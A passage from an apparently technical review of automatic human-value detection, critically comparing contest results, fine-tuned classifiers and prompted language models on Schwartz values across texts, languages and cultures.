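The winning team scored 0.56 by averaging 12 classifiers. It trained DeBERTa and RoBERTa models towards two goals on three portions of the data, then applied one threshold to the averaged probabilities. The number of models does not seem to explain the team's success, because it later found that three of its DeBERTa models did slightly better without the other nine, and the runner-up reached 0.55 with a single large DeBERTa. The runner-up also reported that adding just 100 training arguments raised its score from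 0.53 to 0.55.

More inventive designs did not score higher. Four teams recast the task as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and the best of them scored 0.49. A team that turned each value into a yes-or-no question scored 0.51. The two teams that used older methods instead of transformers scored 0.34 and 0.01.

Kiesel and colleagues also checked whether the teams found the same labels. Together, the top five programs found 74% of the correct labels in the main test, but all five agreed on only 44%. Combining their votes did not beat the best single entry, because each extra correct label came with extra incorrect ones.

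### The 2024 contest: values in news and manifestos

Nine teams took part in the next contest, which used the ValuesML sentences. They had to name the values in each sentence and, as a separate task, say whether each value was attained or constrained. Kiesel and colleagues report much lower scores than the year before. The winner scored 0.39, compared with 0.24 for a fine-tuned BERT and 0.06 for random guessing.

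The task became harder mainly because values are much rarer in these sentences than in the arguments. Most of the arguments have at least two labels, while about half of the sentences have none. A program that assigns every value to every text would score about 0.06 on the sentences, compared with 0.26 on the arguments, so the 2024 winner beat this baseline by at least as much as the 2023 winner did.

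A classifier trained on one kind of text also did poorly on the other. When the organisers ran the 2023 winner on the new sentences without retraining, it scored 0.20, lower than a BERT model trained on the new data. This may be partly because the 2023 winner had learned to assign several values to every text.

The 2024 winner fine-tuned a large multilingual transformer on the original texts. For each sentence, the model also received the two sentences before it, with special markers for the values they expressed, and it used a separate threshold for each value. No other team used neighbouring sentences. Only the top two teams worked with the original languages instead of English translations. Both also used very large models, so the ranking does not show which of these choices helped.

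The runner-up, described in *Arthur Schopenhauer at Touché 2024* (Yunis, 2024), scored 0.35. It simplifies the problem by assigning at most one value per sentence, since 94% of the sentences have one label or none, and by ignoring Humility, which its models never learned to predict. Ignoring one value loses at most 1/19 of the total score. Four classifiers vote on each sentence, and if any of them is confident enough (a probability of at least 0.44 for English and 0.49 for other languages), only the confident votes count.

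Judging whether a value is attained or constrained looks much easier than finding the value. The best programs scored 0.83, against 0.52 for random guessing, but they were tested only on values that were in the sentence. A program that has to find the value first will make mistakes at both steps.

These results are hard to compare with later work because the 2023 contest averaged precision and recall over all values and then combined the two averages, instead of averaging the values' F1 scores. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2023* lists the winner's F1 score for each value, and the plain average of these scores is 0.54, not 0.56. For the 2024 winner, the plain average is about 0.36, not 0.39, which suggests that the organisers used the same formula again.

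### Which gains are larger than the noise?

In 2026 Yeste and Rosso published a series of studies on the ValuesML sentences in English translation. None of the studies distinguishes between attained and constrained values.

*Human Values in a Single Sentence* tests improvements that need only one small graphics card. In *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) vary how much text the classifier is given, how large it is, and whether its input includes descriptions of the values. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) try to use Schwartz's circle of values. The table lists the main results for DeBERTa classifiers. A training run means training a classifier once from a new random starting point.

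| Change | Macro F1 before | Macro F1 after | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 0.281 | 0.311 | 1 |
| Adding counts from a word list | 0.311 | 0.320 | 1 |
| Checking first for any value at all | 0.311 | 0.313 | 1 |
| Averaging three classifiers | 0.320 | 0.332 | 1 each |
| Whole article instead of one sentence | 0.260 | 0.285 | 3 |
| Adding two passages about values | 0.285 | 0.314 | 3 |
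| Larger DeBERTa, whole article | 0.285 | 0.280 | 3 |
| Using Schwartz's circle to choose labels | 0.293 | 0.294 | 5 |

A classifier's score can change when the same training is repeated. In *More Context*, the standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.003 to 0.013 for the smaller DeBERTa model, depending on the set-up, and reached 0.020 for the larger one when the input included the whole article and the added passages. A gain of 0.01 from a single run could therefore be due to chance.

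Yeste and Rosso partly address this with a bootstrap, drawing 2,000 random samples from the test sentences and checking how often the gain persists. The gains from lowering the threshold and from averaging three classifiers both held up in this test. But the bootstrap accounts only for chance in the choice of test sentences, not for chance in training. It also treats sentences from the same article as independent, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

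The evidence is stronger for using the whole article and the added passages, because each improved the smaller classifier in all three runs. The evidence for lowering the threshold is also convincing, since doing so gave a large gain without changing the trained network. The gain from the word list is small enough to be noise.

Comparisons between the studies are much less reliable. A DeBERTa classifier given only one sentence scores 0.311 in one study, 0.260 in another and 0.293 in the third. The studies use slightly different versions of DeBERTa, training settings and thresholds, and together these differences affect the score about as much as giving the classifier both the whole article and the added passages. None of the classifiers in the table reaches the 2024 winner's plain average of 0.36.

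### What the article and the passages add

To take the rest of the article into account, the program marks the target sentence and adds the sentences around it until it reaches a length limit. Adding this context changed the set of labels for 53% of the test sentences. Of those, 25% went from wrong to exactly right, 18% went from exactly right to wrong, and the rest were wrong both before and after. The gain in macro F1 is the net effect of many changes in both directions.

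More text did not always help. With two sentences on either side instead of the whole article, the larger DeBERTa's score fell consistently, from 0.242 to 0.207.

The passages about values come from a collection of 58 that Yeste and Rosso compiled by hand. Some define a value, some give advice to annotators, and some contrast neighbouring values. The program selects the two most similar to the text. In a sentence from one article, a minister argues that the country needs immigration to sustain its living standards. Given only that sentence, the program labelled it benevolence–caring. Given the article and two passages on security–societal as well, it gave the correct label, security–societal. But the same passages led it to wrongly add that label to another sentence in the article.

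Yeste and Rosso also trained the classifier with two passages drawn at random from the 58. It scored 0.311, compared with 0.314 for the well-chosen passages, and the difference was not significant in any run. They conclude that the classifier benefits from seeing the value descriptions in general. That may be right, but the random passages were also about values. Training the classifier with passages on an unrelated subject would show whether the content matters at all.

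### Why checking in stages loses true cases

It seems sensible to determine first whether a sentence expresses any value and then which one. Yeste and Rosso report an F1 of 0.74 for the first step and call it reliably learnable, but that score is modest compared with simple baselines. Half of the test sentences express a value, so a program that labels every sentence as expressing one would score 0.67. Across the whole corpus, a program that used only the original language, and labelled every sentence as expressing a value except those from English and French texts, would score about 0.69 because of the large differences between the annotation teams.

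In *Do Schwartz Higher-Order Values Help Sentence-Level Human Value Detection?*, Yeste and Rosso tried the same idea with broader categories, such as conservation and openness to change. They used a check called a hard gate, which lets the program output tradition, for example, only if a separate classifier has found conservation in the sentence.

Suppose 100 sentences express tradition, and a detector finds 50 of them. If the gate wrongly blocks eight of those 50, recall drops from 50% to 42%. The gate can remove false alarms, but it can't recover the 50 sentences that the detector missed. Recall is already low for rare values, so the loss usually outweighs the benefit of fewer false alarms.

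Yeste and Rosso compared the best programs with and without a gate on eight overlapping groups of values. The program without a gate was significantly better for four groups, and the program with a gate was not significantly better for any. Counting only the sentences that pass the gate can still make it look effective. For one pair of broad categories, the score rose from 0.58 to 0.77 on those sentences but stayed at 0.58 on the full test set.

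The broad categories were also hard to detect. The score for openness and conservation was only 0.42, and openness, the rarer of the two, did much worse. On another pair, values with a social focus and values with a personal one, threshold tuning raised the plain classifier's score only from 0.41 to 0.43. The paper credits tuning with a rise to 0.57, but the programs that reached that score also had extra inputs such as word lists.

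### Choosing labels with Schwartz's circle

A softer way to use the theory is to treat compatible values as evidence for each other. *Beyond Independent Labels* spaces the 19 values evenly around a circle and leaves the trained classifier unchanged. A decoder, which turns the classifier's probabilities into labels, then compares whole sets of labels instead of judging each value separately.

Each value has a margin, which is positive if its probability is above the threshold and negative if it is below. To score a set of values, the decoder adds up their margins, adds a bonus of up to 0.1 for each pair of close neighbours, and subtracts 0.2 for each pair of opposites. Suppose power–dominance has a margin of 0.8 and universalism–concern, on the other side of the circle, has 0.15. Ordinary thresholds would output both. The decoder scores power–dominance alone at 0.8 and the pair at 0.8 + 0.15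 − 0.2 = 0.75, so it drops universalism–concern. If universalism–concern had a margin of 0.3, the decoder would keep both. It can therefore still assign conflicting values to a sentence when the evidence is strong.

The decoder changed the labels of about 2.5% of the test sentences and left macro F1 unchanged. Yeste and Rosso had chosen its settings to keep F1 steady, and they claim only that the labels became more coherent. They measure coherence with a combined cost, which is lower when errors follow the circular order of the values. This cost fell from 0.563 to 0.548. It barely changed with decoders that used a random order of the values or the pairs that most often appear together in the training data.

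That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because Schwartz's circle defines the cost, and a decoder that rewards the wrong neighbours is unlikely to lower it. The results from training are more informative. When Yeste and Rosso built the circle into the training penalty, macro F1 was 0.296, compared with 0.295 for a random circle and 0.293 for none, and these differences are within the noise. Another version, which gave partial credit for nearby values, scored only 0.165.

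It is also unclear whether the classifiers mostly confuse neighbouring values. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* reports that they do, with examples such as benevolence–caring and universalism–concern. But in *Beyond Independent Labels*, only 19% of false alarms are within two steps of a correct value, and 51% are opposite to every correct value. Wrong values picked at random would give about 22% for each. The 51% may include false alarms on sentences with no correct value, which would automatically count as opposite to every correct value, so these figures don't settle the question.

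### Which values remain hard?

The next table gives F1 scores for the winners of both contests, with each value's share of the 2024 test sentences.

| Value | Share, 2024 | Winner 2023 | Winner 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism–nature | 2.0% | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Conformity–rules | 6.3% | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Security–societal | 7.9% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Tradition | 1.4% | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Hedonism | 0.9% | 0.29 | 0.37 |
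| Stimulation | 2.6% | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Self-direction–action | 3.5% | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| Universalism–tolerance | 1.2% | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Conformity–interpersonal | 1.3% | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Self-direction–thought | 1.2% | 0.59 | 0.15 |
| Humility | 0.2% | 0.19 | 0.00 |

Rarity explains some of this. Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2023), in *A Discussion on Open Issues Regarding Human Value Detection in Arguments*, found a correlation of 0.72 between how often a value appears and how well their program detected it. The program detected universalism–nature far better than its frequency would predict, and they suggest this is because the value has its own vocabulary, with words such as "whaling" and "zoos". A word list would therefore also work best for this value. As with the manifestos of ecological parties, a program can do well here just by recognising the topic.

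Self-direction–thought and conformity–interpersonal are more common than hedonism in the 2024 test, yet the winner did worse on them. In *More Context*, Yeste and Rosso never got either value, or humility, above 0.18 with any amount of text, model size or added passages. People can appeal to independent thought or tact while discussing almost any topic, so few words signal either value. The labels for conformity–interpersonal may also be at fault, because the Greek annotators used it for diplomacy and most other teams hardly used it.

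Some of the remaining errors may be defensible labels, and a better model would not fix those. Ferrara and colleagues describe an argument that integration needs rules but doesn't mean giving up European culture. Their program correctly labelled it as tradition and added four other values, including conformity–rules and universalism–concern. Both are mistakes under the official labels, but Ferrara and colleagues think a reasonable person could defend them.

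Humility is hard to detect mainly because the training set has only 107 sentences for it, compared with 4,006 for Security–societal. The best 2024 score for Humility, 0.15, came from a prompted language model that was given no training sentences.

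## How well do large language models measure values when they are asked to?

A large language model can label values without being trained for the task, if it is given a value's definition and a text and asked whether the text expresses that value. GPT-4o, used this way, did about as well as the winning classifier on the arguments from the 2023 contest. The best results so far come from combining a general model with a small fine-tuned one, although some of the gain from fine-tuning comes from learning the habits of one group of annotators.

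### Asking directly

*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) uses a typical prompt. The prompt gives the model the role of an expert on Schwartz's theory, defines one value, and has the model rate a text on a five-step scale from "strongly opposes" to "strongly aligns". The model has to consider intentions and actions as well as phrases like "I value". In another version, the model compares two texts and chooses the one that expresses the value more, with ties allowed.

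To check a text for 20 values, a researcher can put all 20 definitions in one prompt or ask about each value separately. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *EAVIT*, tried both on the 2023 arguments. Listing every definition takes about 2,400 tokens (word pieces), and the models tended to pick values near the beginning or end of the list. Separate questions avoid this problem but make the models more likely to answer yes. Zhu and colleagues put the share of yes answers at over 60%, or 40% if the model first has to find the parts of the text related to the value.

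Those shares can't describe the whole test. An argument has about three of the 20 values on average, judging by the score of the baseline that assigns every value. A model that answered yes 60% of the time would therefore be wrong at least 45% of the time, but the reported accuracy with separate questions is at least 85%.

| Method | Fine-tuned on labelled arguments? | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, prompted | No | 0.27 |
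| BERT | Yes | 0.41 |
| Llama 2 | Yes | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, all definitions in one prompt | No | 0.52 |
| GPT-4o, one question per value | No | 0.54 |
| Winner of the 2023 contest | Yes | 0.56 |
| Llama 2, with explanations and extra examples | Yes | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o, one question per value, reasoning first | No | 0.58 |
| EAVIT (Llama 2 and GPT-4o together) | Llama 2 only | 0.69 |

Fine-tuning raised Llama 2's score from 0.27 to 0.45, so it clearly helps a small model. GPT-4o scored higher than that with only a worked example in the prompt and no fine-tuning. The study did not fine-tune GPT-4o, so the table doesn't show which approach works better for a large model. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and today's much stronger models might score higher.

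### Letting a small model narrow the choice

EAVIT detects values with a fine-tuned Llama 2 and uses GPT-4o or the cheaper GPT-4o-mini only for doubtful cases. The detector labels each text five times, with some randomness. EAVIT accepts values that appear in all five answers, rejects those that appear in none, and sends the rest, with their definitions, to the GPT model.

For the invented sentence about the border law, the detector might find security–societal five times, universalism–concern three times and conformity–rules once. EAVIT would accept security–societal and ask the large model about the other two. On average, EAVIT asks the large model about 3.3 values, which shortens the prompt to about 450 tokens. Labelling about 3,400 texts with GPT-4o-mini this way cost $0.27, compared with $1.90 for asking about every value separately with reasoning.

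GPT-4o-mini wrote a short explanation for each correct label, and the detector learned to produce the explanation along with the value. GPT-4o-mini also generated about 8,000 arguments to add to the training data, many of them for rare values.

The detector seems to help mainly by ruling values out. When Zhu and colleagues let GPT-4o-mini reconsider the values that the detector had rejected, F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.59. The longer prompt may have been harder for the model to process, or the model may have labeled values as present too readily.

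The paper gives the F1 of the GPT-4o-mini version as 0.66, 0.67 and 0.69 in different places, so small differences between versions mean little. EAVIT's lead over prompting alone is larger than these discrepancies, but it had no lead on ValueNet's one-sentence scenarios, where EAVIT and GPT-4o-mini with separate questions both reached 78% accuracy. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached 55%.

Zhu and colleagues also tried to measure the values of individuals. They gave GPT-4 the answers of 20 World Values Survey respondents to ten questions about values and had it argue about 20 topics as each respondent would. EAVIT then inferred the survey answers from these arguments with 78% accuracy, compared with 71% for GPT-4o with a single prompt. GPT-4 copied some of the survey's wording into the arguments, which made the answers easier to infer. One imitated respondent defends television because it is important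 "to have a good time and spoil myself", which is almost exactly the survey's item on hedonism.

### Measuring a writer's values

Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, worked with blogs by real people. Their method, Generative Psychometrics for Values (GPV), cuts a blog into pieces of about 250 tokens. GPT-3.5 Turbo turns each piece into short statements about what the author feels or believes, called perceptions. A fine-tuned model, ValueLlama, then judges whether each perception is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes it. The score of a relevant perception is

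score = P(support) − P(oppose)

and the author's score for the value is the average over all relevant perceptions.

Suppose a blogger is delighted by a teacher's praise and also complains that classmates care too much about marks. For achievement, ValueLlama might give the first perception a 0.90 probability of support and 0.02 of opposition, for a score of 0.88. The second might get 0.2 and 0.6, for a score of −0.4. The blogger's achievement score would be the average of the two, 0.24. A third perception about the weather would not count toward the average.

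Ye and colleagues tested ValueLlama on 200 questionnaire items about values it had not seen in training. For 91.5% of the items, it correctly judged whether the item supported or opposed the value, compared with 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Always answering "support" would score 73%. Part of ValueLlama's lead may come from its training on other questionnaire items, which are written in a similar style.

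The evidence from the blogs is much weaker, because most bloggers support the same values. Ye and colleagues report that 86.6% of the individual scores point in the same direction as the blogger's average, and take this as a sign that GPV measures something stable about each person. But going by the counts in the paper, guessing that every blogger opposes conformity and supports the other nine values would match 84.5% of the scores.

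They also compared GPV with the Personal Values Dictionary on 791 blogs. If both measure the same thing, a blogger who scores high on security by one method should also score high by the other. The correlations for the ten values ranged from almost zero to 0.14. With this many blogs, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.07, and six of the ten were no larger than that.

Ye and colleagues blame the dictionary for its disagreement with GPV, and they have some reason to. In one blog, the dictionary counted "friendly" and "goal" as signs of the author's values, although both words described the author's deskmate. But the dictionary's mistakes don't show that GPV is right. Comparing both methods with a values questionnaire filled in by the bloggers would have been a better check than comparing them with each other.

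### Models trained to recognise values

Kaleido is a small language model that lists the values relevant to a situation and judges whether the situation supports or opposes each one. Its training data, ValuePrism, links values, rights and duties to everyday situations. For example, "stealing bread to save a starving child" supports compassion. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that ValuePrism has about 218,000 entries covering 30,000 situations. People wrote the situations, and language models wrote the values and labels, which human annotators checked for quality.

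Value FULCRA studies the values in chatbots' answers. Its dataset pairs questions meant to provoke harmful answers with language models' answers, each labeled for Schwartz's ten values. Its evaluator, a model fine-tuned on these labels, takes a question and answer and identifies the values in the answer.

*CLAVE* (Yao, Yi and Xie, 2024) combines a large model with a small one to get the benefits of both. Suppose a chatbot explains how to break into a house when asked. The large model first summarises this behaviour as a general concept, "providing steps to commit illegal activities". The program matches this to similar concepts that the large model drew earlier from labelled examples. A small fine-tuned model then takes the text, the value's definition and the concepts, and classifies the answer as adhering to the value (here security), opposing it or unrelated to it. Because the concept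 stays the same when the wording changes, such changes should be less likely to mislead the small model.

Yao and colleagues compared these methods on three sets of chatbot answers. The first comes from Value FULCRA, as do the fine-tuning examples. The second contains edited versions of such answers, some reworded and some changed just enough to reverse the correct label. The third comes from a different collection. The table gives accuracy on Schwartz's values.

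| Method | Same source as training | Edited answers | Different source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, plain prompt | 54% | 68% | 72% |
| Kaleido | 35% | 51% | 60% |
| Value FULCRA's evaluator | 72% | 62% | 78% |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 76% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned | 78% | 71% | 83% |
| CLAVE with Mistral 7B | 75% | 75% | 82% |
| Three crowdworkers combined | 60% | 69% | 89% |

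On answers from the same source, fine-tuning a small model beats prompting a large one by 22 points. Adding worked examples or step-by-step reasoning to the prompt changed the large model's accuracy by only about one point. The concepts make little difference on these answers but help on the other two sets. For this reason, *Value Compass Benchmarks* (2025), a platform for comparing the values of language models, uses CLAVE as its detector.

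Three crowdworkers together matched only 60% of the official labels on the first set, while a fine-tuned model matched 76%, so the model had learned something that ordinary readers don't know. It may have learned Schwartz's theory better than the crowdworkers had, or it may have learned the annotators' habits. The crowdworkers beat every program in the table on answers from a different source, which suggests that the model learned the annotators' habits, although the sets may also differ in how often each label is correct.

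Kaleido's score depends heavily on the test. It scored 82.5% on Ye and colleagues' questionnaire items, which state a value fairly plainly, but only 35% on chatbot answers to harmful questions, where guessing among three labels would get 33%. Neither score is a reliable guide to how well it would do on newspaper articles.

### Ranking texts instead of rating them

"I helped a neighbour move house" and "I gave my brother a kidney" both express benevolence, but to different degrees. One way to measure the difference is to ask a model for a number. Kim and colleagues had several models rate texts from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to +10 (strongly supports it). For 48% of the texts, the models disagreed about whether the rating should be positive or negative.

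Kim and colleagues therefore had models compare texts with each other. Their value-intensity database covers 32 values, duties and rights, with up to 10,000 texts for each. Five models receive a value's definition and two texts in random order, and choose the text that supports the value more. If one text opposes the value and the other is unrelated to it, they should choose the unrelated one. The models compare each text with 30 others drawn at random.

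A Plackett-Luce model turns these choices into scores. It treats a ranking as a series of picks, in which a text's chance of being picked next depends on its score θ relative to those of the texts still left. For k texts, with θ₁ the score of the text in first place and θₖ that of the text in last place, the probability of the ranking is

P(ranking) = ∏ⱼ e^θⱼ / (e^θⱼ + e^θⱼ₊₁ + … + e^θₖ), for j = 1 to k

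The program looks for the scores that make the observed rankings most probable.

In an invented example, models compare three texts on the value of security. Text A calls for more police to keep families safe, B advises locking the door at night, and C gives the price of paint. The models rank A above B in 8 of 12 comparisons, and B above C in 9 of 12. The best-fitting scores are 1.79 for A, 1.10 for B and 0 for C. Raising e to these powers gives 6, 3 and 1, which reproduce the results, since 6/(6 + 3) = 8/12 and 3/(3 + 1) = 9/12. The probability of the full ranking A, B, C is 6/10 × 3/4 = 0.45. The scores also predict that A would rank above C in six of seven comparisons, though no model has compared those two texts.

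Kim and colleagues put the scores on the scale from −10 to +10 by subtracting the average and stretching the result until the most extreme text reaches 10 or −10. In the example, A gets 8.6, B gets 1.4 and C gets −10. C, the text about the price of paint, now appears strongly opposed to security, because comparisons show only the order of the texts, not where neutral lies. The real database reduces this problem by including roughly equal numbers of supporting and opposing texts. Seven models also check the finished scores, and people correct the implausible ones. Even so, a score of zero mostly means that a text is average for this collection.

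Kim and colleagues compared both methods on 10,000 texts for each Schwartz value, using ValueNet for the human labels.

| Measure | Rating | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Variance between models | 12.6 | 2.1 |
| Texts on which models disagree about the sign | 48% | 29% |
| Average change when the prompt is reworded | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Agreement with human labels on the sign | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Agreement with human labels on which of two texts ranks higher | 77.4% | 84.2% |

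The drop in variance is less impressive than it looks, because a ranking score pools many comparisons, and pooling makes any measurement steadier. Rescaling also removes differences between models in their average score. If one model rates every text three points higher than another, that difference adds to the variance of the ratings, but it would disappear if the ratings were rescaled as the ranking scores are. A fairer comparison would first average several ratings from each model and rescale them.

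The better agreement with human labels is harder to dismiss, though Kim and colleagues chose to compare texts in pairs partly because this worked best on ValueNet, which also supplied these labels. A separate study with 25 human evaluators supports the result. The database's scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, compared with 2.1 to 4.2 points for direct ratings by four models. People also chose the same text as the database in 85.3% of pairs. The two texts were on average 2.8 points apart when people disagreed with the database, compared with 6.4 points when they agreed.

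### What does agreement among models show?

Models that agree with each other may be making the same mistakes. Suppose seven models each label 70% of texts correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority label is correct for 87% of texts. If they all make the same errors, they agree on every text, but the majority label is correct for only 70%.

Language models are probably closer to the second case, even though they have different developers, because they learn from much of the same text. Cultural assumptions are a likely source of shared errors. Seven models trained mainly on English could all take "not following the crowd" as a sign of freedom, as most of Hanel and colleagues' British students did. The models would agree perfectly but be wrong about most of the Brazilian students, who chose self-discipline.

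The human checks in VALUEFLOW would miss such an error. When Kim and colleagues sorted texts into value categories, they accepted a category if at least five of seven models chose it or if it led by two votes. People reviewed only the remaining cases, so they never saw a misreading shared by all seven models. These reviewers also saw the models' votes and were told to use them as evidence. NEVU's labels for news events have the same weakness wherever its models all agreed.

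A model's agreement with itself is even weaker evidence. *VALCON* (2026) tests whether a model that has written a text to express a certain value later identifies that value in the text, without seeing the original conversation. Failing this test shows that a model is unreliable, but a model will still pass if it misinterprets a value, such as tradition, in the same way both times.

Agreement with people is better evidence, but its strength depends on who those people are. In *ValueBench* (2024), GPT-4 Turbo agreed with a single human annotator, a master's student in sociology, on 80% of 100 pairs of chatbot answers. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the four people who checked GPV's perceptions had similar backgrounds. Yao and colleagues say their test data are mostly English and may favour the concerns of English-speaking regions.

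Researchers could have readers from several countries label the same texts, then check which country's readers the models match. If the models matched British readers much better than Brazilian ones, adding more models to the panel would not help. Kim and colleagues have built Arabic, Chinese and Korean versions of their database, but they left out the human corrections, so those scores come from the models alone.

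## Does value detection still work when the language or culture changes?

Value detectors do worse on texts that differ from their training data, but existing tests rarely show whether language, culture or the type of text causes the drop. In the 2023 contest, the winning team's F1 fell from 0.56 on the main test to 0.40 on arguments from an Islamic religious text, and to 0.27 on arguments from the *New York Times*, even though most of the training arguments were about American controversies.

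### Another language or another culture?

Suppose a program has learned to label the values in American speeches in English. Translating one of those speeches into Spanish changes the language but keeps the speaker, issue and culture the same. A speech given in English in the Indian parliament comes from a different culture. A Turkish newspaper article differs in both language and culture, so if the program fails on it, we can't tell which difference caused the failure.

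Researchers often treat a language as if it were a culture, as UniVaR does. But Spanish is the main language of about 20 countries, and Belgium has three official languages. Even a country is only a rough guide to people's values, which differ far more within countries than between them.

Some language groups in ValuesML mix countries. Scharfbillig and colleagues collected manifestos in nine languages from 12 countries, so the English ones are Irish, British and American, and the German ones are German and Austrian. The Dutch-language manifestos come from the Netherlands, but in at least one Dutch-language news article a Flemish politician talks about relatives in Belgium's green party.

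This makes some comparisons impossible to interpret. Values, particularly universalism and benevolence, are generally more common in manifestos than in news. If the English manifestos express more universalism than the English news, the reason could be the difference in the kind of text or in the mix of countries the texts come from.

### A religious text and a newspaper

The 2023 contest had two small extra tests, with arguments from sources that were not in the teams' training data. One used 279 arguments from the Nahj al-Balagha, which the organisers date to the tenth century. The other used 80 arguments from 12 *New York Times* articles about the pandemic. Kiesel and colleagues report each team's best F1 on each test, so a team's scores on different tests may come from different versions of its program.

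| Program | Main test | Nahj al-Balagha | *New York Times* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on each test | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Winning team | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Every value for every argument | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The last row helps explain the drop. A program that ignores the text also loses about half its score, because values are rarer in the extra tests. About 90% of the arguments in the main test have at least two value categories, compared with 41% of those from the *New York Times* and 33% of those from the Nahj al-Balagha. Culture doesn't explain this pattern well, because 81% of a set of 100 arguments from Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, have at least two. That is much closer to the figure for the mostly American main set than the *New York Times* figure is.

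F1 falls when a value becomes rarer, even if the detector's error rates stay the same. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the arguments that express universalism–concern and wrongly flags 20% of the others. If 37% of arguments express the value, its F1 is 0.75. If only 6% do, wrong flags outnumber correct ones and its F1 is 0.32.

Those are roughly this value's real shares in the main test and the Nahj al-Balagha. We can calculate them from the F1 scores of the program that assigns every value, because its F1 for a value with share p is 2p/(1 + p). The next table gives these shares for five values, with the winning team's F1 scores.

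| Value | Share, main | Share, Nahj al-Balagha | F1, main | F1, Nahj al-Balagha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 26% | 26% | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| Face | 6% | 13% | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Universalism–concern | 37% | 6% | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| Tradition | 10% | 10% | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| Conformity–interpersonal | 4% | 3% | 0.61 | 0.24 |

The score for achievement, which is equally common in both tests, barely changes, while the score for face nearly doubles in the religious text, where that value is twice as common. Rarity could explain most of the drop for universalism–concern, but it can't explain the drops for tradition and conformity–interpersonal, which are about as common in both tests. The programs seem to recognise those two values less well in the religious text, although only about nine of its arguments express conformity–interpersonal.

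The *New York Times* test is too small to rank programs. Based on the same formula, only one of its 80 arguments appears to express conformity–interpersonal. The top program on this test found that argument with no false alarms, for an F1 of 1, while the winner of the main contest missed it and got 0. Because only 17 of the 20 categories occur in the test, this one argument accounts for about 0.06 of the difference in average F1, which is most of the gap between 0.34 and 0.27.

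The programs also disagreed more on the new texts. On all three tests, about three-quarters of the correct labels were found by at least one of the top five programs. But all five agreed on 44% of the correct labels in the main test, 37% in the *New York Times* and 29% in the Nahj al-Balagha. Relying on a single program is therefore riskier with unfamiliar texts than the combined three-quarters figure suggests.

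Even the score of 0.40 is weak evidence of how well a program can read a medieval Arabic text. Researchers derived the arguments from a Farsi translation of the Arabic, merged similar conclusions and translated the result into English. One argument opposes giving to the poor in secret because "by showing others how to help the poor, we spread this work". Crowdworkers then labelled it as benevolence–caring and universalism–concern. A high score would show that a program agrees with crowdworkers about short modern English arguments, which scholars of the original text might read differently.

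The main set allows a better test of culture. It includes 399 arguments from an Indian debating site, written in English with the same premise-and-conclusion structure as the American ones. The contest scored them together with the rest. Scoring them separately would test detection on a different culture with nearly the same language and format, though only 83 of them are in the test set.

### Nine languages, all of them familiar

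The 2024 contest used ValuesML, so programs could analyse news and manifestos in their nine original languages. All nine were also in the training data, so the results show how well programs handle languages they were trained on, but not whether they would work in a new one. Researchers could check this by training a program on eight of the languages and testing it on the ninth.

The contest ranked programs on all nine languages together. The winning team's paper, *Hierocles of Alexandria at Touché* (Legkas, Christodoulou and colleagues, 2024), gives scores by language for a small early model. The table lists these scores beside the number of labelled sentences in the training and validation sets.

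| Language | Sentences with a value | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hebrew | 4,992 | 0.24 |
| Turkish | 4,284 | 0.28 |
| German | 3,876 | 0.25 |
| Greek | 3,658 | 0.26 |
| Bulgarian | 3,624 | 0.23 |
| Dutch | 3,265 | 0.19 |
| Italian | 3,262 | 0.23 |
| English | 2,590 | 0.22 |
| French | 1,111 | 0.03 |
| All | 30,662 | 0.30 |

It is unclear whether these scores come from a separate model for each language, according to the text, or from one model trained on all of them, according to the table's caption. Separate models are more likely, because a model also trained on the eight other languages would probably not have done so badly on French.

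The scores mostly follow the amount of labelled data, with a rank correlation of about 0.83, rather than how well the annotators agreed. French has by far the lowest score, even though the French experts had the second-highest agreement of the nine teams. They marked few sentences as expressing a value, which left the model little to learn from. The table is therefore not evidence that French speakers express their values less clearly, or that multilingual models are bad at French.

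### Is it better to read the original or a translation?

The organisers also supplied English translations of the texts in the other eight languages. Kiesel and colleagues conclude that multilingual models did best, because only the top two teams used the original texts. But those teams' programs also differed from the others in ways unrelated to language.

The winning team tried both kinds of text, which allows a fairer comparison. Each score in the table is for a different version of the team's program.

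| Model | Original languages | English translation |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-RoBERTa-xl (multilingual, very large) | 0.38, 0.39 | not tried |
| XLM-RoBERTa-large (multilingual) | 0.34, 0.36 | 0.35 |
| RoBERTa-large (English only) | not tried | 0.37, 0.37, 0.37 |
| DeBERTa-v2-xxl (English only, very large) | not tried | 0.37 |

Only XLM-RoBERTa-large was run on both the original texts and the English translations, and it did about equally well on each. The best score for the originals is 0.02 higher than the best for the translations, but it came from a very large model that was not run on the translations. A gap that small could also come from chance differences between training runs. Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024) lists four of the winning team's English versions ahead of the runner-up, which used the originals. The team's other methods therefore seem to matter more than whether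 the text is translated.

Reading a sentence in its original language can also help a program because the language indicates which team of annotators labelled it, and so how many labels to expect. Legkas and colleagues gave their multilingual program a separate set of final layers for each language, partly because similar sentences in different languages might have different labels. This design makes sense for the contest, but part of any resulting gain would come from imitating the annotation teams rather than from understanding values.

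### What translation adds and removes

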